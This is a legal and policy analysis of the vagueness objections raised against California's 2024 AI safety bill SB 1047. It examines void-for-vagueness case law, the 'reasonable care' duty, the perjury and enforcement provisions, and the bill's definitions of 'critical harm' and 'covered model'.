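# Vagueness objections to California's SB 1047: "critical harm," "reasonable care" and the laws that followed

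## SB 1047 and the rule against vague laws

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required their developers to take "reasonable care" against an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm," which included disasters such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage or a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Critics objected, among other things, that developers could not tell from these terms what they had to do. Most critics meant this as a complaint about drafting, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also raised it as a constitutional objection. American courts can strike down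 a law that is too vague to follow.

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Senate first passed it on May 21 and the Assembly on August 28. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes a day later. The legislature sent the final text (the "enrolled bill") to Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22, so critics who wrote a month apart were often reading different texts.

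The California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed most duties on the company that trained a "covered model," broadly one that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer had to set up cybersecurity protections, be able to shut the model down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to send the state Attorney General a compliance statement every year and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year.

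### Void for vagueness

The constitutional guarantee of due process includes a right to know what the law requires. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), Justice Anthony Kennedy quoted a 1926 case to restate the rule that a statute violates due process if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning" and would disagree about how it applies. Courts call such a law void for vagueness.

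The doctrine has two grounds. The first is fair notice, which requires that a person of ordinary intelligence have a reasonable chance to find out what the law forbids or requires. The second is preventing arbitrary enforcement. If a law sets no standard, police, prosecutors and juries make policy case by case, possibly with prejudice. Early in the twentieth century, businesses used the doctrine mainly against economic regulation, and they usually complained about lack of notice. From the 1950s on, the Court applied it more often to laws that let the police target unpopular groups, and arbitrary enforcement became the more prominent concern.

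The Constitution requires more clarity from some kinds of law than from others. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village had required shops to buy a $150 license before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewelry, pipes and rolling papers, sued before the village enforced the ordinance against it. An appeals court found the ordinance vague because nobody could be sure whether it covered an ordinary pipe, or a paper clip on sale next to *Rolling Stone* magazine, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

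Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion set out what makes the test stricter or looser. Economic regulation gets a looser test because businesses plan carefully, can read the law in advance and can often ask the regulator what it means. Civil penalties also loosen the test because the consequences of a mistake are less severe than under a criminal law. So does a requirement of knowledge or intent (lawyers call it scienter), because it makes people less likely to break the law by accident. Most importantly, a law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right has to be clearer. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls the scheme a series of "blunt categorizations," and much does depend on how a court labels a law.

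*Hoffman Estates* also shows why the form of a lawsuit matters. A challenger can attack a law "on its face," asking the court to strike it down entirely, or "as applied," arguing only that the law gave no fair warning about the challenger's own conduct. Flipside brought a facial challenge. Marshall held that, where no constitutional right is at stake, such a challenge succeeds only if the law is vague in all of its applications. Flipside's failed because the village's guidelines plainly covered the "roach clips" it sold. Quoting an earlier case, Marshall also distinguished an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard," which can survive, from a law that specifies no standard of conduct at all. The Court has since relaxed the all-applications rule. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal sentencing case, it denied that one clear application is enough to save a vague provision.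 But a business still has a hard case to make if it wants a court to void a civil regulation before anyone has enforced it.

### Complaints about drafting

Most people who called SB 1047 vague were not claiming that it broke the constitutional rule against vague laws. On May 8, 2024, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee on behalf of ten trade associations. The letter, Daylami's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opposed the bill's "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements." For example, developers had to report "unsafe" behavior by a model, but the bill did not define "unsafe." The bill also gave duties to anyone who "operates" a computing cluster, which might mean the owner of the hardware, of the software that runs it, or of a single instance. Daylami cited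 no constitutional rule. She argued on policy grounds that uncertainty would raise costs and drive development out of California, and that the state should wait for federal standards.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and a prominent defender of open-source AI, came closer to the idea of fair notice in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He described a "huge gray zone" and imagined a developer who releases a model with safeguards that seem reasonable at the time. A few years later, views about AI have shifted, and an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were, in hindsight, not reasonable. This is a real worry about any standard that a jury applies after the event, but it does not by itself make a law void. Ng also pointed out that leading researchers disagree about what harms models might cause, but this gives limited support to a vagueness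 objection. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Fox* that a rule is not vague merely because a fact is hard to prove; it is vague when it is unclear which fact must be proved. Whether a given model could help someone build a weapon is mostly a problem of proof.

On July 1, Wiener replied to the startup accelerator Y Combinator and to Andreessen Horowitz in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Y Combinator had written that the bill's terms would be "fodder for judges." Wiener said that his office had tried to draft "as tightly and clearly as possible," granted that any bill's language can improve, and invited both firms to send better wording, which he said neither had done. He spent more of the letter on liability, arguing that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law and that the bill added something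 narrower and clearer. The letter was a fair enough reply to a complaint about drafting, but it did not defend the contested words.

### The constitutional argument

Andreessen Horowitz answered on August 2 with *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He led with other constitutional claims, chiefly that the bill burdened interstate commerce and reached conduct outside California. Vagueness was the fifth of the seven objections he then listed.

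Ramaswamy first objected to undefined words. The bill's definition of artificial intelligence relied on "outputs," "influence" and "environments" without explaining them. The bill also required "reasonable assurance" of safety (the legislature changed this to "reasonable care" later that month), and explained only that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. He accepted that courts and agencies could settle these meanings in time, but argued that until they did, developers would hold back during the years when AI development mattered most. He then turned to the Constitution in a single sentence, writing that the vagueness created another avenue for legal challenges because vague laws, "particularly those that attach criminal penalties, may be unconstitutional."

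For this he cited three cases in a footnote, none about ordinary business regulation. His lead citation, *FCC v. Fox*, was about what broadcasters may air. *United States v. Davis* (2019) was about a criminal statute, and *Butcher v. Knudsen* (2022) was about a rule requiring political committees to register, which affects political speech.

*Fox* states a principle that seems to fit SB 1047, that laws regulating "persons or entities" must give fair notice, but it is weak authority for striking down a new statute because the statute's terms are broad. In deciding whether a broadcast was indecent, the Federal Communications Commission had long counted it in the broadcaster's favor if an expletive was isolated and passing. The Commission changed this policy in 2004 and applied the new one to programs from 2002 and 2003, including two live award shows on Fox and an episode of *NYPD Blue* on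 ABC. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each. The Court ruled for the broadcasters because the Commission had not given them notice of the change before the programs aired. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* summarizes the holding as finding the standards vague "as applied to these broadcasts." The Court did not find the words "indecent" or "patently offensive" too vague in general. *Fox* would therefore have been useful to a developer if California had reversed its own reading of SB 1047 and then punished conduct from before the change.

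### Perjury and its removal

Ramaswamy's mention of criminal penalties mattered because a criminal law faces the stricter vagueness test. The bill he was reading created one basis for prosecution by requiring a senior officer to certify certain facts to the state under penalty of perjury.

The certification requirement had softened by July. Under the March text, developers who made a "positive safety determination" had to certify under penalty of perjury that they could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The July certification instead described the nature and size of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the chance that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

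Y Combinator told founders that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener called this categorically false. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model could not qualify. Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, conceded most of this but said that California law requires willfulness, which he defined as willingness to commit the act plus knowledge of the facts. He still thought officers would be in an untenable position, because they would have to choose which risks to list in their certificates and might face charges for leaving out a dire but unlikely one. He expected their lawyers to tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates of little use.

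Wiener had the stronger legal argument. An officer who did not foresee a risk cannot knowingly lie about it, and under *Hoffman Estates* a knowledge requirement weakens a vagueness claim. The prediction about overlong certificates is more persuasive, but it is a policy objection.

The August amendments made the dispute moot by removing the words "under penalty of perjury." That criminal sanction had given Andreessen Horowitz its best claim to a stricter test. Under the enrolled bill, the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, still had to sign a yearly statement covering almost the same difficult assessments of harm and residual risk.

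### Civil enforcement

Section 22606(a) of the enrolled bill let the Attorney General bring a civil action "for a violation of this chapter." The remedies did not all have the same trigger:

| Remedy against a developer | What the Attorney General had to show |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations | A violation, from 2026 on, that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that was an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
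| Injunction or declaratory judgment | A violation |
| Damages, including punitive damages | A violation; section 22606(a) set no separate threshold of harm |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the penalty could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Auditors and operators of computing clusters faced smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation, even if no one was harmed.

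This does not match what Wiener told the two firms in July. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs." The enrolled text was broader in three ways. An imminent threat to public safety was enough for a penalty, even before any harm occurred. Any bodily harm or property damage caused by the violation was also enough, even if it was not catastrophic. And the Attorney General could seek an injunction for a violation alone. Later amendments do not fully explain the difference, because the March text already allowed remedies for an imminent risk, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in April. Wiener was describing the case in which enforcement seemed most likely, but he overstated his point by presenting that case as a legal limit.

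Vagueness mattered more because the state could seek an injunction before a catastrophe, so developers needed to know whether their precautions were adequate while nothing had yet gone wrong. If the state could have acted only afterward, few developers would ever have needed to know exactly what the law required.

Even so, a court would probably have started from the looser test, because SB 1047 regulated businesses and its sanctions for developers were civil by the time it passed. A state agency also had to issue yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, including more specific requirements under the developer's duties, according to the full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). In *Hoffman Estates* the U.S. Supreme Court observed that administrative rules will often clarify an uncertain standard in economic regulation. But the first guidance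 was not due until January 1, 2027, a year after penalties could begin.

A challenger could have replied that the village in *Hoffman Estates* also imposed only civil fines, of $10 to $500, yet conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal," and that the Court thought the ordinance's "prohibitory and stigmatizing effect" might call for a relatively strict test. Penalties in the tens of millions of dollars, plus punitive damages, might have persuaded a judge to read SB 1047 more strictly too. But Flipside lost even under the stricter test, because the ordinance clearly covered some of what it sold. A developer that trained a covered model with no safety protocol would have been in a similar position. A developer that had written a protocol and tested in good faith would have had a stronger case, but it would have been an as-applied challenge, which could arise only after the state had sued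 over whether those steps were enough.

No court ever ruled on these vagueness objections, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The state never enforced the bill, and developers never had a law to challenge.

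## The duty of "reasonable care" against "unreasonable risk"

SB 1047's central duty, in section 22603, applied before any harm occurred. The California Legislature's enrolled text required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protections in the protocol, if they worked, had to satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to take reasonable care in testing for that risk and in adding "other appropriate measures" against it. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure people could trace any critical harm back to the model.

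A separate rule, section 22603(c), prohibited releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The rule did not mention care, so on a literal reading, a developer that tested thoroughly but honestly misjudged the risk could still have broken it. In ordinary negligence law, taking reasonable care usually means not exposing others to unreasonable risks, and a California court might well have read the ban as requiring only reasonable care. But the bill did not make this connection explicit, and it defined neither "reasonable care" nor "unreasonable risk."

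### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The legislature reached this wording late. The March standard was whether a developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. By June, "reasonable assurance" had replaced it. The text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed for its June 18 hearing called for a protocol that provided reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as not meaning full or practical certainty, so developers could tell they did not need to be 100 percent sure, but not whether 99 percent or 90 percent was enough.

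The same committee removed a provision that had made the standard much harder to apply. Earlier drafts exempted a developer from most duties if it could give reasonable assurance, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The committee's staff also found the timing confusing.

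Some critics claimed that "reasonable assurance" would require developers to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collects these claims. The bill's definition of the term ruled out such a requirement, and Brookings suspects that the misreading contributed to the phrase's removal from the bill.

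Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, made a different objection in a letter of July 23. It opposed letting the state enforce reasonable assurance before any harm had occurred, while best practices in the field were still "the subject of original scientific research." Anthropic already had a written safety policy much like the protocols in the bill. Its leaders had spent months drafting that policy and still found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted developers to choose their own precautions and the state to hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed, a larger change than replacing "assurance" with "care."

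The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved a package of amendments on August 15, and the Assembly amended the bill's text on August 19, according to FastDemocracy. The package gave Anthropic part of what it wanted:

| Anthropic's request in July | The enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the developer's protocol in judging "reasonable care" | Made protocol quality one of four factors, and did not limit them to catastrophes |
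| Before any harm, act only against a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Limited developers' civil penalties mainly to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but allowed injunctions for other violations |
| Leave the contents of the protocol to the developer | Let developers write the protocol, but required its contents to meet the duty of reasonable care |
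| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator | Abolished it, and moved its work on guidance and audits to the state's Government Operations Agency |

The amendments replaced assurance with care throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the sponsors' reasons in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways, that developers cannot foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law.

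The change from "assurance" to "care" also shifted what a court would examine, from how confident a developer could be in a model to what the developer did. Developers know far more about their own conduct than about what a new model might do, so the amendment made the duty easier to follow. Brookings thought it probably also made the duty less demanding. On August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who opposed the bill, acknowledged "additional flexibility and clarity" in the amended version but still saw "substantial problems" with how it worked.

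### No settled practice

Reasonable care is easiest to judge where people broadly agree on what careful work looks like. The best argument against the amended bill was that AI developers had no such agreement. Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had made this point to Wiener on August 7, before the wording changed. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she called the available standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped." She also wrote that the bill required firms to follow guidance that "does not yet exist," which was an overstatement because developers only had to "consider" guidance. But her point about testing applies equally to reasonable care. If no accepted test shows whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a developer cannot know which tests a court will later expect.

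On August 23, a coalition of trade associations asked in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* whether it is "ever reasonable to move forward with a model" if the developer cannot completely rule out a critical harm through someone else's misuse. The answer is yes, because the bill prohibited unreasonable risks, which implies that some risks are acceptable. Carmakers likewise sell cars knowing that some drivers will crash them. The bill did not settle the harder question of how much risk may remain when the possible loss is enormous and nobody can measure its probability with confidence.

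Some of the strongest support for this objection comes from Choi (2024), a legal scholar who favors negligence liability for AI developers. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, he argues that reasonableness works well where a community shares norms and less well where opinion is "deeply fractured and contested." He cites software as a warning, because people have tried for decades to define reasonable software development and there is little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer than another. He adds that the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment."

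A developer also could not protect itself just by copying its competitors, because a court can find a whole industry careless. Choi suggests that a "customary care" standard, which courts use for doctors and lawyers, might suit AI better for now. Under that standard, a professional who follows a recognized school of practice is not negligent merely because other schools disagree. Choi sees some hope of agreement among AI developers, since they are few and use similar methods. The Chamber's own letter also pointed to draft guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had issued in July, so developers had some guidance, though no finished standard.

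### The reply from negligence law

Supporters answered that the duty was not new. Brookings argued that tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, that the phrase had centuries of precedent, and that SB 1047 mostly clarified what it meant for the largest models. Choi agrees that courts can hear negligence claims against AI developers without a new statute. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 316, a 2025 bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, treats potential negligence liability as a reason for companies to invest in safety. If "reasonable care" were too vague to guide anyone, the same objection would apply to negligence law in general.

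This is a good reply, but it proves less than its supporters wanted. A negligence claim needs an injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed the tort of negligence. After an accident, a jury can look at the particular precaution that was missing. SB 1047 required a developer to decide in advance which precautions were adequate against every kind of critical harm, and the developer's auditor and the Attorney General could question that decision even if no harm had occurred.

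Still, laws do impose standards of reasonableness before harm occurs. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the conditions, and police can ticket a driver who has hit no one. But drivers, unlike AI developers, have a great deal of shared experience to draw on in judging what is safe. An AI developer can learn from centuries of negligence cases which considerations matter, such as how serious and foreseeable a harm is and how burdensome it would be to prevent, but not how many weeks to spend testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

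The bill was clearer than the common law about whether developers had to guard against malicious uses of their models. Choi notes that people generally have no duty to stop third parties from causing harm, though there are exceptions, and that courts might disagree about whether a developer should foresee malicious uses. SB 1047 would have settled the question for covered models by requiring their developers to guard against such uses. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that this was one of the bill's main benefits. The company now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain.

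Anthropic was still uneasy about enforcement before harm occurred, and called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach." Calvin answered that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That standard would have made a lawsuit over a minor lapse in care hard to win.

### The four factors and state guidance

Section 22606(b) gave courts some help. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court had to consider:

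- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigor of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm.

Anthropic had asked for something like the factor on protocol quality, but the list came from the bill's June text, which required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions using five very similar considerations. The August amendments put a shorter version into the statutory text, where developers could rely on it without waiting for a regulator or judge to adopt it.

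The factors would have narrowed the argument in court. A developer with no protocol, or with one it ignored, would have had a weak defense. The factors were less useful for a developer acting in good faith, since "quality" and "rigor" are also matters of judgment. The comparison with other developers was the most concrete factor, and it moved partway toward Choi's customary care. But all four factors were "relevant but not conclusive," so even a protocol better than every competitor's did not guarantee that a developer had met the duty. The text also applied the factors only to "reasonable care," not to the separate ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

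The state's yearly guidance could have added detail, but developers only had to consider it. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, developers needed an audit every year from 2026, but neither the guidance nor the state's binding rules for auditors were due until 2027. Anthropic pointed out that auditors would have to measure compliance with the whole duty, including "reasonable care," and worried that poor implementation could draw audits away from the core safety questions.

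Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205), also from 2024, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Unlike SB 1047, it presumed that developers had used reasonable care if they met the act's specific duties and any rules from the state's Attorney General. The state could rebut the presumption, but developers still had more certainty than under SB 1047 because they could work through a list of tasks and expect to be fairly safe.

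Colorado's version has not produced a useful precedent. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act in April 2026, and the case was still going in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). The state repealed and replaced the act on May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The duty of care had not yet taken effect, so no court had applied it to a developer.

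### How courts have treated similar words

The U.S. Supreme Court has long accepted standards that depend on judgment, even in criminal law. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), businessmen charged under federal antitrust law argued that they could not know which restraints of trade a jury would find unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the argument, writing that the law is "full of instances" in which a person's fate depends on correctly estimating "some matter of degree."

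Eight years later, the Court reached the opposite result in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921). A wartime statute had made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, and the government prosecuted a St. Louis grocer for overpricing sugar. The Court struck the provision down because it set no standard for deciding what was unreasonable. A jury might have compared the grocer's price with his costs, other shops' prices or the price of sugar before the war.

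The two decisions may be consistent because courts could draw on earlier antitrust cases, while the price law left each jury to choose its own measure. "Reasonable care" is much closer to *Nash*. A challenger would have done better to attack "unreasonable risk," arguing that there was no agreed measure of acceptable catastrophic risk from AI, just as there was none for the fair price of sugar.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) makes that argument difficult. The Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause required judges to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate how risky that was, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The government warned that striking it down would endanger dozens of other laws with terms such as "substantial risk" and "unreasonable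 risk." Justice Antonin Scalia answered that almost all of those laws require courts to judge the risk of a particular person's conduct on a particular occasion, and that the Court generally did not doubt their constitutionality.

SB 1047 would mostly have fitted Scalia's description, because a court would have examined a specific developer's model, protocol and test results. The duty before training fits less well, since the model did not yet exist, but the court would still have been judging the developer's actual written plan. A challenge asking a court to strike down the reasonable-care duty entirely would very probably have failed.

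### Unclear words and unknown facts

A rule can be clear and still be hard to follow because the facts are uncertain. A well-known formula from negligence law helps to separate the two problems. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

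B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. The formula is only an illustration. It was not part of SB 1047, and judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

Suppose a model might cause a $500 million loss and one precaution would remove the risk. If the chance of the loss is 0.1 percent, the formula justifies spending up to $500,000 on the precaution. If the precaution would only halve the risk, the limit is $250,000. But if experts' estimates of the chance range from 0.001 percent to 1 percent, the limit for a precaution that removes the risk ranges from $5,000 to $5 million.

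"Reasonable" means the same thing at both ends of that range. The thousandfold difference comes entirely from the probability, which is a fact about the model and the world. Better testing might reveal that probability, but rewording the statute would not. Much of what critics called vagueness in SB 1047 was uncertainty about facts of this kind, and under *Fox* a law is not vague merely because a fact is hard to establish.

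Some of the uncertainty did come from the bill's wording, however. The bill did not specify whose estimate of the probability should count when experts disagreed, how to weigh deaths against the cost of precautions, or how cautious to be when the estimates were poor. A developer might honestly rely on the 0.001 percent figure and decide against a $100,000 precaution. If disaster followed, a jury might find the 1 percent figure more convincing and conclude that the developer was careless, which is the kind of hindsight judgment Andrew Ng worried about.

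The factor covering the quality of a developer's risk investigation would have offered some protection, because the developer could show why its estimate was sensible at the time. A list of required tests would have offered more protection, but SB 1047 left that detail to later guidance. When the legislature returned to the subject with SB 53 in 2025, it left out the duty of reasonable care.

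## The definitions of "critical harm" and "covered model"

SB 1047's duty of reasonable care applied only to developers of covered models, and only to the risk of critical harm. Section 22602 defined both terms. Critics said the definition of critical harm was far too broad and developers might not be able to tell whether their models were covered.

### The four parts of "critical harm"

The California Legislature's enrolled text listed four kinds of harm. Each counted only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version that the bill called a covered model derivative, had "caused or materially enabled" it:

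- **(A)** someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- **(B)** cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and a model carries out the attacks or gives "precise instructions" for them;
- **(C)** a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
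- **(D)** "other grave harms to public safety and security" that are of "comparable severity."

The bill then excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second was harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do the harm. The third was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

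SB 1047 did not give a number for "mass casualties," so a developer could not tell whether ten deaths would be enough or whether injuries counted. This was easy to fix, and the legislature used a number in SB 53 a year later. But the gap would rarely have changed what a developer had to do, because a test of whether a model can help make nerve gas does not distinguish between an attack that kills 20 people and one that kills 200.

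The phrase "precise instructions" is harder to interpret. A working attack program would surely qualify, and a general lesson on network security would not. But a model might find an unknown flaw in a power company's software and describe it without explaining how to exploit it. It is unclear from the bill whether such a description would be precise enough.

"Materially enabled" mattered most, because in many of the feared scenarios a person causes the harm and the model only helps. The August amendments added the word "materially," and supporters explained it in different ways. Calvin wrote that a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger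 who favored the bill, took the phrase to mean a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome.

These explanations lead to the same result in easy cases but to different results when a model makes an attack faster or cheaper. Suppose a model helps a group build a weapon in one year instead of three. The model contributed significantly, but the group might eventually have attacked without it. A developer would have had to decide before release whether such help counted.

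### How the definition changed

Before the June amendments, the bill defined "critical harm" by reference to an overlapping term, "hazardous capability," which meant a model's capability to be used for one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection merged the two terms and dropped the "significantly more difficult" test. Its staff thought the test excused too much. For example, if a robot stabbed several people, its maker could argue that a person could just as easily have done the same with a knife.

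The committee replaced the comparison with a narrower exclusion for harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible." The staff admitted this was imperfect, partly because the information online might have come from another advanced AI. The enrolled bill addressed that problem by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. It also required that the information be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person."

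Calvin explained the second change by saying that if a model expertly combined obscure virology papers into a plan for a biological weapon, the developer should not escape responsibility just because the papers were public. That aim is sensible, but the wording does not quite achieve it. Anyone can download a free paper, so in one sense it is accessible to an ordinary person. Calvin's reading works only if "accessible" also means that an ordinary person could understand the papers and combine them.

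Information from smaller AI models, those below the bill's thresholds, counted as publicly accessible. As those models improved, the exclusion would also have grown to include more of the information a covered model could provide.

The legislature rewrote part (C) more than once:

| Version | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| June 5 text | Act "autonomously" in a way that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it with the necessary mental state, and cause bodily harm, theft or property damage |
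| Committee proposal for June 18 | Act autonomously in a way that would be a "serious or violent felony" if a human did it with the "requisite mental state" |
| Enrolled bill | Act with limited human oversight and cause death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it |

The June proposal was the easiest to apply, because California's Penal Code lists the felonies that count as serious or violent. The enrolled bill covered many more crimes. It also dropped the instruction to imagine a human with the mental state the crime requires, which made the test less clear. If a model moved money out of other people's accounts, the same act by a human could be theft or a mistake, depending on the person's intent. A court would probably have assumed guilty intent, since part (C) would otherwise hardly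 ever apply to a machine, but the earlier drafts had made this explicit.

### Automated phishing

The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained in its August floor alert that critical harm included "not only weapons of mass destruction, but also automated phishing campaigns." The bill did not mention phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. But a phishing campaign could have qualified under part (B) if it was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or under part (C) if a model ran it largely by itself.

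Either way, the campaign would have had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If the average victim lost $500, it would have needed a million victims. If criminals ran the campaign themselves and used a model only to write the emails, part (C) would probably not have applied, because humans were in charge. The coalition was right that the definition could include automated phishing, but it was misleading to leave out how large the campaign had to be. Its complaint fits the later wording better than the June proposal, since ordinary fraud is not on the Penal Code's lists of serious and violent felonies.

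The coalition could have made a stronger point about how to add up the damage. Part (B) expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks," but part (C) had no similar phrase. It was therefore unclear whether the damage from thousands of small frauds, committed by copies of one model working for different people, could be added together to reach $500 million.

### "Other grave harms"

Part (D) was the most open-ended. Defenders of such a catch-all usually argue that courts read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. Lawyers call this rule *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind."

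The rule would have helped courts judge severity. The first three parts of the definition supply two measures, mass casualties and $500 million in damage, so a court could hardly have treated a $5 million loss as comparable. In June the committee also changed "grave threats" to "grave harms," which made it clearer that danger alone was not enough.

The rule helps less in deciding what kind of harm qualifies, because weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by machines have little in common except their scale. If a model helped someone spread a crop disease that destroyed $2 billion of harvests but injured nobody, part (A) would not apply, because it requires mass casualties. A court might decide that the loss was comparable to the damage in parts (B) and (C), or that the legislature had deliberately left financial losses out of part (A). AGORA's copy of the bill includes an instruction to construe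 the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which favors the broader reading.

The Supreme Court struck down the clause in *Johnson* even though it also followed a list of examples. SB 1047's catch-all was easier to defend because its list contained a dollar figure and described actual disasters. Even if a court had found the catch-all too vague, the bill's severability clause would have let the court remove it, as part (D), and keep the rest. Developers would still have had to guard against the three specific kinds of harm.

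### Which models were covered

The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that can infer from its inputs how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments." Andreessen Horowitz objected that this definition might cover ordinary tools, and Y Combinator suggested that the bill could apply to Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied that the definition resembled the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and that legislators had consulted European Union officials to align it with the EU's AI Act.

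Wiener's better answer was that the definition of artificial intelligence did not determine by itself what the bill covered. A search algorithm might well count as artificial intelligence, but until 2027 the bill would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to reasonably estimate the cost itself, using average cloud prices when training began. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) would also have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

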